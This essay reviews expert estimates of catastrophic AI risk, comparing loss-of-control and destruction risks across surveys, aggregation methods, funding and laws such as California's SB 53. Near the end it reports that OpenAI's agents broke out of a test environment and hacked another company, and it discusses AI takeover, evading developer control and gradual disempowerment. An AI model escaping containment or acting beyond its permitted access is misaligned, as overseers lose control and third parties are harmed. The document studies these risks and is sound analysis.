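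In a separate discussion of disempowerment, Willis and colleagues called the likelihood of an AI takeover over the course of a century "unknowable", and in 2024 saw no compelling evidence that one could happen within 30 years. They also said it was unclear how a catastrophe would follow even if people lost control of a highly capable system.

That last doubt does not arise for anyone who counts permanent loss of control as a harm in itself. RAND's scale for human capabilities could in principle record such a case, because it runs up to the complete loss of all capabilities. But the team found harm to human capabilities the hardest of the four kinds of harm to define, and deliberately left the definition vague.

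"No compelling evidence" also doesn't mean "very unlikely". The team warns that low confidence in a finding doesn't mean low probability. It cited several surveys of AI researchers as a record of what researchers believe, but didn't adopt the surveys' figures.

The team listed precautions even without a probability. They include keeping people in charge of high-risk decisions, monitoring AI systems after release, and being able to modify or withdraw a system that causes harm. For recovery after an AI catastrophe, the team wrote "not applicable", because nobody knows what people would be recovering from. For nuclear war, it could recommend storing food and medical supplies.

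### A call for a United Nations office

On 1 March 2021, more than a thousand experts from 65 countries met online for World Future Day, where participants raised the idea of a central United Nations office for long-term threats to humanity. The Millennium Project, a foresight organisation, consulted further experts and published the proposal in April. Its *Proposed UN Office of Strategic Threats* (2021) argues that UN agencies deal with many separate problems, but that none is responsible for identifying threats to human survival and coordinating work on them.

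The Millennium Project's list includes loss of control over future forms of AI, nuclear escalation, uncontrollable pandemics, an asteroid collision and a weakening of the Earth's magnetic shield. It also includes a particle accelerator accident and a single person building a weapon of mass destruction. The project left out shrinking water supplies, ethnic violence and the concentration of wealth because it judged that they don't threaten extinction. Loss of control over AI is therefore listed as a possible cause of extinction, and disempowerment without extinction wouldn't qualify.

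The list came from deliberation, and nobody assigned the threats probabilities or ranked them. An accelerator accident therefore appears on equal terms with nuclear escalation, despite the reassuring record of cosmic-ray collisions. This is a serious weakness for readers who want to know which threats to fear most, but it matters less for the proposal itself. If nobody at the United Nations is watching for such threats, that gap exists whichever of them is most likely. The office would need better estimates to choose what to work on.

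The Millennium Project hoped that the General Assembly would pass a resolution in September 2021 requesting a feasibility study, which would not itself have created an office. The project needed governments to put the resolution on the agenda, and there is no sign that the Assembly passed one.

### Likelihood–impact grids

Planners who have rated threats on coarse scales often combine the ratings in a grid, with likelihood on one side and impact on the other. The cell that a threat falls into determines its priority. Here is an invented corner of such a grid:

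| Chance in the next ten years | 1 to 10 million deaths | 10 to 100 million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | High | Very high |
| 0.1% to 1% | Medium | High |

Suppose an epidemic has a 1.1% chance of killing 1 million people, and a famine has a 0.9% chance of killing 9 million. Because the boundary is at 1%, the epidemic is rated high priority and the famine medium. The grid therefore ranks the epidemic first, even though the famine's expected deaths are more than seven times higher (0.009 × 9 million = 81,000, compared with 0.011 × 1 million = 11,000).

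This happens because each cell covers a wide range. In the "high" cell on the left, expected deaths run from 10,000 (1% of 1 million) to 1 million (10% of 10 million). In the "medium" cell below it, they run from 1,000 to 100,000. Any two threats with expected deaths between 10,000 and 100,000 could therefore be ranked in the wrong order.

Narrower bands would reduce the error. If each band's upper limit were only twice its lower limit, a threat in one cell could be at most about twice as bad as a threat in the cell above it. But planners would have to judge whether a chance was nearer 1% or 2%, and for many catastrophes they can't. For example, the published estimates for nuclear war that RAND found would span every row of almost any grid.

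The last column causes a different problem if it has no upper limit. On a scale that ends at "billions or more", a war that kills 2 billion people scores the same as human extinction. A grid can still work reasonably well for sorting ordinary emergencies, where planners mainly need to separate frequent small problems from rare large ones. It is much less useful for comparing catastrophes, because the differences that matter most may all fall within one cell.

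### Why slow loss of control fits a grid badly

To place a threat on a grid, planners need an event that either happens or doesn't within a set period. Unlike an asteroid strike, gradual disempowerment may not happen on a particular day, because it occurs through many small handovers of control. Planners could estimate the chance that people will have permanently lost control by 2050, but they would first need to agree on what counts as permanent loss and how to recognise it.

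They might instead rate each handover separately. For example, a government might consider ten handovers, such as letting AI systems set interest rates, assess benefit claims and draft laws. It judges each one very likely but minor, since officials could still take the decision back, so all ten get a low priority. Yet after all ten, the government may no longer employ anyone who knows how to do the work, and it may have no practical way to reverse course. The grid misses this danger because it has no cell for the ten handovers combined.

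The impact scale creates another difficulty, because peaceful disempowerment would get the lowest rating if the scale measures only deaths or financial losses. Adding a measure of lost freedoms would help, but planners would still have to decide how much permanent loss of self-government is equivalent to a million deaths. They would also need to record whether people could undo the harm, since a ten-year loss of control and a permanent one might look identical in their first year.

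Slow threats also rank low when planners look only a few years ahead. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey placed AI near the bottom of the two-year list but fifth on the ten-year list. By the time a gradual loss of control ranked high on a two-year list, it might be too late to reverse it easily.

A form of horizon scanning that Wintle and colleagues call issue-centred scanning suits such a process better. People monitor a known issue for further signs that it is developing, without having to assign it a probability or a number of deaths. For example, a government could track how many of its decisions officials can still make without AI, and test this regularly by having them try. It would have to choose in advance how large a decline should prompt action, because each year's change might look too small to matter.

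## Where the kinds of evidence agree and clash

The main studies asked different people about different events, so their results can differ more or less than the respondents' opinions do. In this table, "merged" marks a question that counted either outcome in a single answer. The figures are medians, except the Delphi study's, which are means.

| Study and respondents | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Control risk | Destruction risk |
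|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference participants | 2008 | Human extinction | 2100 | Not asked | AI 5%, nuclear war 1%, natural pandemic 0.05% |
| Bensinger's poll, 44 people working on AI risk | 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do as intended | None | 30%, merged | 30%, merged |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | Not asked | AI 0.38%, nuclear weapons 0.074%, natural pathogens 0.0018% |
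| Tournament, experts | 2022 | Human extinction | 2100 | Not asked | AI 3%, nuclear weapons 0.55%, natural pathogens 0.01% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 22 people | 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | 2100 | Not asked | Sceptics 0.12%, concerned group 20% |
| AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI | None | 5%, merged | 5%, merged |
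| AI Impacts, 1,580 AI researchers | 2024 | The same | None | 10%, merged | 10%, merged |
| Delphi study, 272 specialists in AI risk | 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2030 | AI pursuing its own goals 17%, power centralization 18% | Weapons and cyberattacks 21% |
| Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees | 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25%, merged | 25%, merged |
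| LEAP, over 300 AI experts | 2026 | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity | 2030 | Not asked | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |

Five rows in the table come from studies with no question about losing control, and four come from studies that combine it with extinction. Only the Delphi study has separate figures for loss of control, but they cover just five years and include reversible harms. None of the studies estimates the chance that people permanently lose control but survive, so they can't show whether losing control is a larger or smaller risk than destruction.

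### Over 10% against 1% or less

The Delphi panel gave most AI risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and one of them 21.5%, whereas LEAP's experts gave at most 1%. These figures are not directly comparable because the thresholds are very different. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study counted a million deaths as catastrophic, while tournament questions about the death of a tenth of humanity require about 800 million.

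Any disaster that met LEAP's threshold would also meet the Delphi study's lower one. The same person could therefore give 21% to the Delphi question and 1% to LEAP's, if she believed that about one in twenty of the disasters that met the lower threshold would also reach the higher one.

LEAP's experts also gave a much smaller AI disaster (50 deaths or $100 billion of damage) a 62% chance by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave it a one-in-four chance by 2031, but it's unclear whether that figure is conditional on the event happening at some point. If it is, the chance by 2031 is roughly 0.62 × 0.25, or 16%. Both 25% and 16% are close to the Delphi panel's figures. The events aren't identical, since LEAP's requires far fewer deaths and the Delphi study also counts harm to things like democracy, but most of the apparent clash seems to come from the definitions.

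The Delphi team says its results agree with those of forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. That is a loose standard, because estimates of 2% and 19% would meet it. Some real disagreement could remain, and the table can't show how much.

### Disagreement about the same event

Different definitions can't explain the disagreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Both groups answered the same question with the same deadline, but one group's estimate was 0.12% and the other's was 20%, more than 160 times as high. The tournament's superforecasters and experts also shared a definition of extinction, yet their estimates of the risk from AI differed eightfold.

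The summit attendees' 25% and the AI researchers' 10% are harder to compare because the summit's question covered every cause, which should have raised the answers, but only up to 2100, which should have lowered them. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction from any cause was only three points above their median for AI. If that is a fair guide, other causes don't account for the 15-point gap. It more likely arose because the summit's organisers invited people who already worked on existential risk.

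### What recurs, and where it breaks down

**Technological threats rank above natural ones.** Only the Oxford poll and the tournament asked about both. Oxford participants thought AI was 100 times as likely as a natural pandemic to cause extinction. In the tournament, the ratio was 300 among experts and about 200 among superforecasters. The low estimates for natural threats rest on more than opinion, since humanity's long survival suggests that the natural risk is below about 0.1% per century.

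The high technological figures have no such support. Ord attributes about ten of his 17 percentage points of existential risk to AI and three to engineered pandemics, but *Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that he dramatically overestimates both. The pattern also doesn't hold for smaller disasters. Oxford participants thought a natural pandemic was more likely than an engineered one to kill a million people, and superforecasters thought natural pathogens were slightly more likely than engineered ones to kill a tenth of humanity.

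Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters mainly for the most extreme outcomes. In the tournament, experts' extinction estimates were higher for AI, nuclear weapons and both kinds of pathogen, but they gave a slightly lower chance that a natural disease would kill a tenth of humanity. In LEAP, experts put the smaller AI disaster at 62%, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the general public.

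The result also depends on who counts as a specialist. AI researchers understand the technology, but their median is well below that of the summit attendees, who work on its dangers. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), an older survey, found a similar split in views on the long-run effects of human-level AI. Two groups that Müller and Bostrom call theoretical put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 18% and 24%, while two technical groups put it at 6% and 8%. None of these surveys can show how much of the split is due to self-selection.

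Individual experts' answers vary widely, which a table of medians doesn't show. The summit attendees' answers ranged from 5% to 95%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the variation in LEAP's early forecasts, which were mostly about AI's progress and effects. It attributes roughly half of that variation to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

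### Five estimates, three averages

Studies differ partly because their organisers combine the answers in different ways. Suppose five experts put a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%.

- The arithmetic mean is (0.1 + 1 + 2 + 10 + 50) ÷ 5 = 12.6%.
- The median is 2%.
- The geometric mean of odds is about 2.9%.

To get the last figure, we turn each probability *p* into odds, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). A 10% chance becomes 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 0.111. The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. Their product is about 2.29 × 10⁻⁸, and its fifth root is 0.0297. Turning that back into a probability gives 0.0297 ÷ 1.0297, or 2.9%.

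For these same five people, a team would publish 12.6% if it reported the mean, as the Delphi team did, and 2% if it reported the median, as LEAP does.

The mean is the right choice for a reader who thinks each expert is equally likely to be correct. Also, if two disasters can't both happen, the mean estimates for each add up to the mean estimate of the chance that either happens. But one person's answer accounts for 10 of the 12.6 points here, and she may have misread the question.

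The median avoids this problem, but Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* that medians are awkward to combine. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligence at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 90%, 10% and 50%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, and multiplying them gives a 25% risk. But multiplying each expert's own two estimates gives 9%, 5% and 45%, with a median of 9%.

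The geometric mean of odds treats the step from 0.1% to 1% as about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, which suits estimates that differ by factors of ten. Using odds also ensures that the average chance of the disaster and the average chance of avoiding it add up to 100%. The geometric means of the five raw probabilities are 2.5% for the disaster and 84.7% for avoiding it, which add up to only 87.2%.

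Its weakness is that it is very sensitive to low estimates. If the most optimistic expert had said 0.0001% instead of 0.1%, the result would fall from 2.9% to about 0.7%, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero would make the result zero. This is a serious drawback because people find tiny probabilities hard to express.

No formula for combining expert estimates is best for every purpose. Beard and colleagues cite research suggesting that methods which give outlying opinions more weight do better than plain averaging. They also report Alexey Turchin's view that safety planners should look at the earliest date AGI might arrive instead of the median forecast. Every kind of average works best when people's errors are independent.

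### Weighting experts by their record

Researchers could instead give more weight to the experts with better judgment. In Roger Cooke's method, experts first answer test questions whose answers the organisers know or can easily find out. For each question, they usually give a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. A well-calibrated expert's ranges will contain it about nine times in ten. The organisers score experts on their calibration and on how narrow their ranges are, since anyone could include the true value by giving an enormous range. They then use the scores to weight the experts' answers to the question they want answered.

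Suppose one expert does well on the test and gets a weight of 0.8, while another does badly and gets 0.2. If the first puts a risk at 1% and the second at 20%, the weighted average is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%, or 4.8%. With equal weights it would be 10.5%.

Beard and colleagues say several studies have found that weighting experts by their scores on test questions is more accurate than simple averaging, but they don't think the method suits existential risk. Test questions help only if skill at answering them carries over to the real question, and there are no past human extinctions to ask experts about. Organisers could ask about AI milestones in the next year or two, but there is no obvious way to tell whether people who predict those well are also good at forecasting the end of the century.

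In the 2022 tournament, weighting participants by their short-range accuracy would probably have changed the average estimate of long-run risk very little, but weighting them by their reciprocal scores would have lowered the average for AI risk.

Other ways of weighting experts also have problems. Experts can rate one another, but Beard and colleagues think such ratings often mean little. Organisers can also favour experts who give consistent answers. Bamber and Aspinall asked experts about sea-level rise from melting ice sheets, then asked some of them again two years later without letting them refer to their first answers. An expert whose answer changes may have been guessing or may have learned something. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that LEAP's repeated surveys may help distinguish guessing from learning.

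### Sixty-seven published probabilities

Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of 13 kinds of hazard. The claims covered civilisational collapse and other major catastrophes as well as extinction. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

The team rated ten methods on four criteria: rigour (making good use of scarce evidence), uncertainty (handling and reporting doubt well), accessibility (whether a small research group could use the method), and utility (whether the results help people set policy and explain risks to others).

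| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
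| Averaged expert surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted expert surveys | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The best-known analytical argument is the doomsday argument, which is based on our place in human history. People alive today are unlikely to be among the first 5% of all humans, so the number still to come is probably limited. Depending on the version, the estimates range from a less than 2.5% chance of human extinction within the next 5,100 years to a 20% chance within the next century.

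Toy models use historical data but can be just as unstable. Two groups of researchers estimated the risk of a pandemic from influenza experiments by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance of a biosecurity failure. Although they used the same model, their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Fault trees and Bayesian networks map the combinations of failures that could cause a disaster. Bayesian networks work better when one failure makes another more likely, but they need a probability for every link. They score among the best overall, along with adapted large-scale models (such as climate models) and structured elicitation.

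Beard and colleagues find no single best method, but they recommend much wider use of structured elicitation, especially for AI. One of their examples is an unpublished study by David Manheim, who asked infectious disease experts about a natural disease that would kill a billion people. Many disputed that this could happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, then had them consider what such a disease would have to be like. This produced usable answers and reasonable agreement. Only one expert still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

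Researchers have since used more structured methods, including the 2022 tournament and the 2025 Delphi study, but neither produced agreement on the worst outcomes. The ratings in the table are also informal expert judgments, so they deserve some of the same caution.

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues in a published reply that researchers have to study how severe an event would be as well as how likely it is, because an existential catastrophe is defined as passing some threshold of harm. He adds that methods that are easy to use tend to give worse results, and that a probability is worth calculating only if it could affect a decision, which it often can't. He summarises the reply in the institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*.

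The ratings mostly support his second point. The three most accessible methods score poorly on almost everything else, and the three highest-scoring methods are all hard to use. Weighted surveys are an exception because they are hard to use and still score badly.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept this trade-off but argue that the field could easily improve on both counts. That seems right, because many of the faults they found are easy to fix. Researchers can explain how they reached a number and how unsure they are with almost no effort, yet many of the sources include neither explanation. Beard, Rowe and Fox think researchers leave these out mainly because they fear looking less credible.

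They also answer that terms like "existential catastrophe" can carry value judgments, and that a claim's purpose affects how good it needs to be. An earlier draft of their review, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018), illustrates the second point. An insurer needs an accurate probability, but someone comparing two dangers may only need to know which is more likely. A figure published to draw attention to a danger may not be good enough for either purpose.

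### Who defines the danger

A more basic objection is that a narrow group of people chooses which outcomes count as catastrophes and then rates them, a problem that better elicitation wouldn't solve. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" whose main beliefs are that people should explore becoming posthuman, that the best future contains the most total well-being, and that effects on the distant future often matter more than effects on people today.

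Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of views that includes the second belief. Yet these beliefs shape what researchers count as a disaster. By Bostrom's definition, even a billion years of sustainable and fair life without advanced technology would be an existential catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp think the same narrowness distorts the ratings. They argue that AI ranks high partly because people can tell a more complete story about how it might kill everyone, whereas climate change has more data behind it but mostly does harm through other problems. They would rather ask how much any process adds to the overall risk. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an online essay, likewise argues that risk depends on society's vulnerabilities and responses as well as on the hazard, and that matching each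 catastrophe to one cause is therefore misleading.

Funding may reinforce the pattern. In a preprint of the same work, Cremer and Kemp (2021) calculated that Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. If funders support people who share their concerns, those people become the experts in the next survey, and their answers seem to confirm the funders' views. The answers could still be right, but they would be less independent of those views than they look.

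Cremer and Kemp say that these scholars deliberately seek influence, and that the scholars' ideas have already reached the United Nations and the British government. This answers the possible objection that the scholars are only exploring ideas. Another possible objection is that some futures are bad on almost any view. Cremer and Kemp largely concede this for extinction, but say people soon disagree about other futures.

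The large surveys of AI researchers are a further reply, because they show that the concern extends beyond a small circle. But an organisation focused on existential risk wrote the question, so the surveys don't answer the complaint about definitions.

Widening the panel to include the public would also help more with deciding which futures are unacceptable than with estimating how likely they are. The public has as much right as any expert to make that decision, but having the right doesn't make its estimates more accurate.

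Cremer and Kemp propose studying the likelihood of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which societies are worth having. Separating the two would be fairly easy for destruction risk, since people with opposite values can count the same deaths. It would be much harder for control risk, which depends more on what people value.

Even defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction isn't perfectly neutral. The philosopher Hilary Greaves considers and rejects this definition in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, partly because humanity is bound to die out eventually. A researcher would therefore have to say when extinction would be too early, and the answer depends partly on what people hope humanity will do first.

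## How ratings become research and policy priorities

A high rating alone doesn't make a threat a priority. Whoever sets the budget also needs to know how far money or law can reduce the threat, and how much other people are already doing about it. Most studies of experts measure neither. People often cite experts' probabilities to support decisions about research and law, but in the best-documented cases there is no evidence that the probabilities changed the decision.

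### From a rating to a priority

Suppose a government has a fixed budget that could remove either 1% of a control risk or 2% of a destruction risk. These invented ratings lead to opposite choices:

| | Control rating | Reduction | Destruction rating | Reduction | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 10% | 0.10 points | 3% | 0.06 points | Control |
| Second panel | 1% | 0.01 points | 1% | 0.02 points | Destruction |

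The budget would remove 2% of the destruction risk or 1% of the loss-of-control risk, so spending it on preventing loss of control is better only if that risk is rated more than twice as high. A panel that rated loss of control at 5% and destruction at 3% would rank loss of control first, but spending the money on preventing destruction would still reduce risk more (by 0.06 percentage points rather than 0.05).

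The 1% and 2% are also judgments, and they matter as much as the ratings. If the budget would remove only 0.5% of the control risk, the first panel's result would reverse, with a reduction of 0.05 points for control against 0.06 for direct destruction. The figure might be that low because the experts were too optimistic, or because earlier spending had already paid for the easiest measures. Some of the summit attendees seem to have had the second reason in mind when they scored problems by how neglected they were.

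The example also assumes that the two outcomes are equally bad and never occur together. If losing control would often lead to mass death, money spent on keeping control reduces both risks, and the 0.10-point figure understates its value.

Researchers can ask experts about remedies as well as risks. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 specialists in fields that included AI safety, critical infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction. Of the 27 measures they considered, three stood out as effective and technically feasible: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. These ratings are more useful for setting budgets than ratings of risk alone, but they don't estimate how much risk each measure would remove per dollar.

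### Different remedies

Food reserves, shelters and vaccines limit deaths from many causes, including some nobody has thought of. They do very little against permanent loss of control, because people who are well fed can still be powerless.

The main ways to reduce the risk of losing control of AI are testing systems, keeping people in charge of important decisions, and limiting where companies and governments deploy systems that they can't reliably stop. These measures have to work in advance, because nobody can reverse a permanent loss of control. By contrast, a vaccine that arrives a year into an epidemic can still save millions of people.

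Some measures address both risks. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute notes that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, had to get in on a USB drive. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning, says in the same report that blueprints for chemical weapons are freely available, yet attacks are rare because laws and police control the supply chains. Such barriers work against both terrorists and AI systems that need weapons or materials. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, replies that he fears an AI that could build its own weapons from almost nothing. If he is right, these barriers would help less against the most capable systems.

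A list that ranks the two risks doesn't show that reducing one can increase the other. Cremer and Kemp warn about the dangers of exceptional actions to prevent catastrophes. Worldwide surveillance, for instance, might stop someone from building a bioweapon at home, but it would also make a dictatorship much harder to overthrow.

### Where the research money went

The clearest figures on research funding are quite old. Cremer and Kemp's tally of Open Philanthropy's grants up to December 2021 lists $196 million for AI, $99 million for biosecurity, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks, with no separate category for nuclear war.

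AI received about 59% of the $332 million, and biosecurity 30%. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* give AI a similar share of total existential risk, about 60%, but engineered pandemics only about 20%. The similarity for AI doesn't establish that the funder followed the probabilities. The tally includes grants from before Ord published his book in 2020, some of the AI money went to problems unrelated to existential risk, and the amounts don't show why anyone made the grants.

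To show that expert estimates influence funding, we would need evidence such as a funder's statement that it would have spent less on AI if the estimate had been 1% instead of 10%. The tally contains no such evidence. Funders may also influence the estimates, since they help decide who becomes an expert. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to establish Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which now advises policymakers on how to interpret AI risk estimates.

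Matching the shares wouldn't show that the money was well spent, either. A funder who follows the reasoning in the invented example would spend the next dollar where it would reduce risk most, which could leave the highest-rated threat with nothing.

### The 2023 statement

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that said preventing extinction by AI should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

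The statement contains no probability, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. It doesn't rank the three dangers or propose a budget for any of them. Individual signatories may have had survey results in mind, but there is no evidence that survey estimates determined the statement's wording or were used to support it. The statement also covers only extinction, so it leaves out peaceful disempowerment.

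*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* collects several polls that reused the sentence. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. At the Harvard event in 2026, agreement among the self-selected audience was 93% beforehand and 96% afterwards. Respondents in these polls didn't have to make any trade-offs, so a voter could agree that AI, pandemics and nuclear war should all be priorities and still oppose more spending on any of them.

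### Laws that name loss of control

Several recent laws, bills and codes list loss of control alongside weapons that could kill many people. Stix and colleagues give three examples: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's Senate Bill 53, and the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that two US senators introduced.

Companies that sign the European code must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The companies estimate the likelihood and severity themselves, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. Under the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), they generally have to use state-of-the-art measures unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out. This puts the burden of proof on the company and doesn't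 require anyone to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. The drafters may have known the survey results, but no one has shown that those results determined the list.

California's legislature went further and defined a catastrophe. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

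- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under California's SB 53, a model that evades control counts only if there is also a risk of enough injuries or damage to meet the harm threshold. Gradual disempowerment doesn't count, both because it needn't injure anyone and because it doesn't happen in a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises the threshold and acts such as evading control as if any one of them were enough.

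SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties is also far lower than those in research on global catastrophes. LEAP's experts used "catastrophe" to mean the death of about 800 million people, so a legislator who quoted their 1% or 5% in support of SB 53 would be quoting the probability of a very different event.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a predecessor to SB 53 in 2024, then convened a working group that recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The legislature tried to turn these recommendations into law with SB 53, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The bill's formal findings cite the group's report and testimony at hearings, but no elicited probability. Some legislators may have had such a number in mind, but the official justification didn't depend on one.

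New York's RAISE Act is harder to trace to expert ratings, and there is no sign that an elicited number influenced it. In October 2025, before the state settled the final version, the Future of Privacy Forum noted that the bill's liability standard was narrower than California's and required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This is a legal test of a particular company's conduct, and courts wouldn't use a survey median to apply it. There is also no sign that elicited numbers influenced the law behind RAND's assessment or the proposal for a United Nations office, both of which named threats without giving their probabilities.

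### A public estimate of 10%

In September 2026, one person's risk estimate got more attention than most expert panels have. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed and put his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) also quotes Hubinger as saying that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems improve themselves. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that this was his personal view, not an official Anthropic estimate.

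The next day, the BBC asked Hinton about the figure. He said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). A month earlier he had told CNN that anyone who gave such probabilities was making a wild guess. The two remarks are consistent, but the one to CNN got less attention. His answer to the BBC is weak support for the figure, because the interviewer gave him the number first.

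The same 10% appears in AI Impacts' latest survey, which might look like confirmation. It isn't, because Hubinger was making a much stronger claim:

| Who | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 2036 | Over 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity | 2050 | 5% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 3% |
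| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |

LEAP's median is half of Hubinger's figure, even though LEAP's experts considered a period 14 years longer, counted events with far fewer deaths and assumed rapid progress. If the danger stayed at 10% per decade, the total risk by 2100 would be over 50%, about twice the summit attendees' median for a more broadly defined event. But Hubinger may expect most of the danger to come in the next few years, so that total shouldn't be read as his forecast for the century.

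An individual estimate like this has some advantages over a panel's. Hubinger put his name to it, explained what he was worried about, and works where he can see unreleased models. LEAP's survey closed in June, before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company. But the public heard about Hubinger's number because it was alarming, and a colleague who privately put the risk at 0.1% would not have made headlines. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. He is in a good position to know, but this is his impression, and a confidential survey of all staff would be much better evidence.

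Individual estimates vary as much as the panelists' answers. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The headline is about AI killing everyone, but Scribner illustrates the article with the Delphi panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, and a purely financial loss could count towards that figure.

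The predicted event also changed as the story spread. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives Hubinger's deadline correctly in the article, but the summary at the top has "this decade", about six years too early. Sanger and Volz, in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, write of "maybe a 10 percent chance of the end of civilization", which some people could survive. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, includes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano among those backing the warning, but Christiano spoke of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which needn't involve extinction.

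### How officials and critics responded

President Trump replied, "No, I don't have any," when asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. He was concerned that the United States might lose the AI race, and said it led China by about a year (Mason, 2026, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*). The Los Angeles Times' *'It's going to be fine'* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "We'll always have something to stop them."

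Trump addressed whether people could stop a dangerous system and the drawbacks of slowing down, without offering a different probability. Whether or not someone accepts Hubinger's 10%, they could agree with Trump about China or think he was far too confident about stopping a dangerous AI. The same article quotes an anonymous industry source who considered most of the administration "accelerationist", but named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director as the most worried.

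Other officials were divided. The Pentagon rejected the extinction warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union and some American lawmakers called for limits that same week. A British government spokesperson said that no country could tackle the risks alone and that Britain's AI Security Institute would keep testing advanced models, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*.

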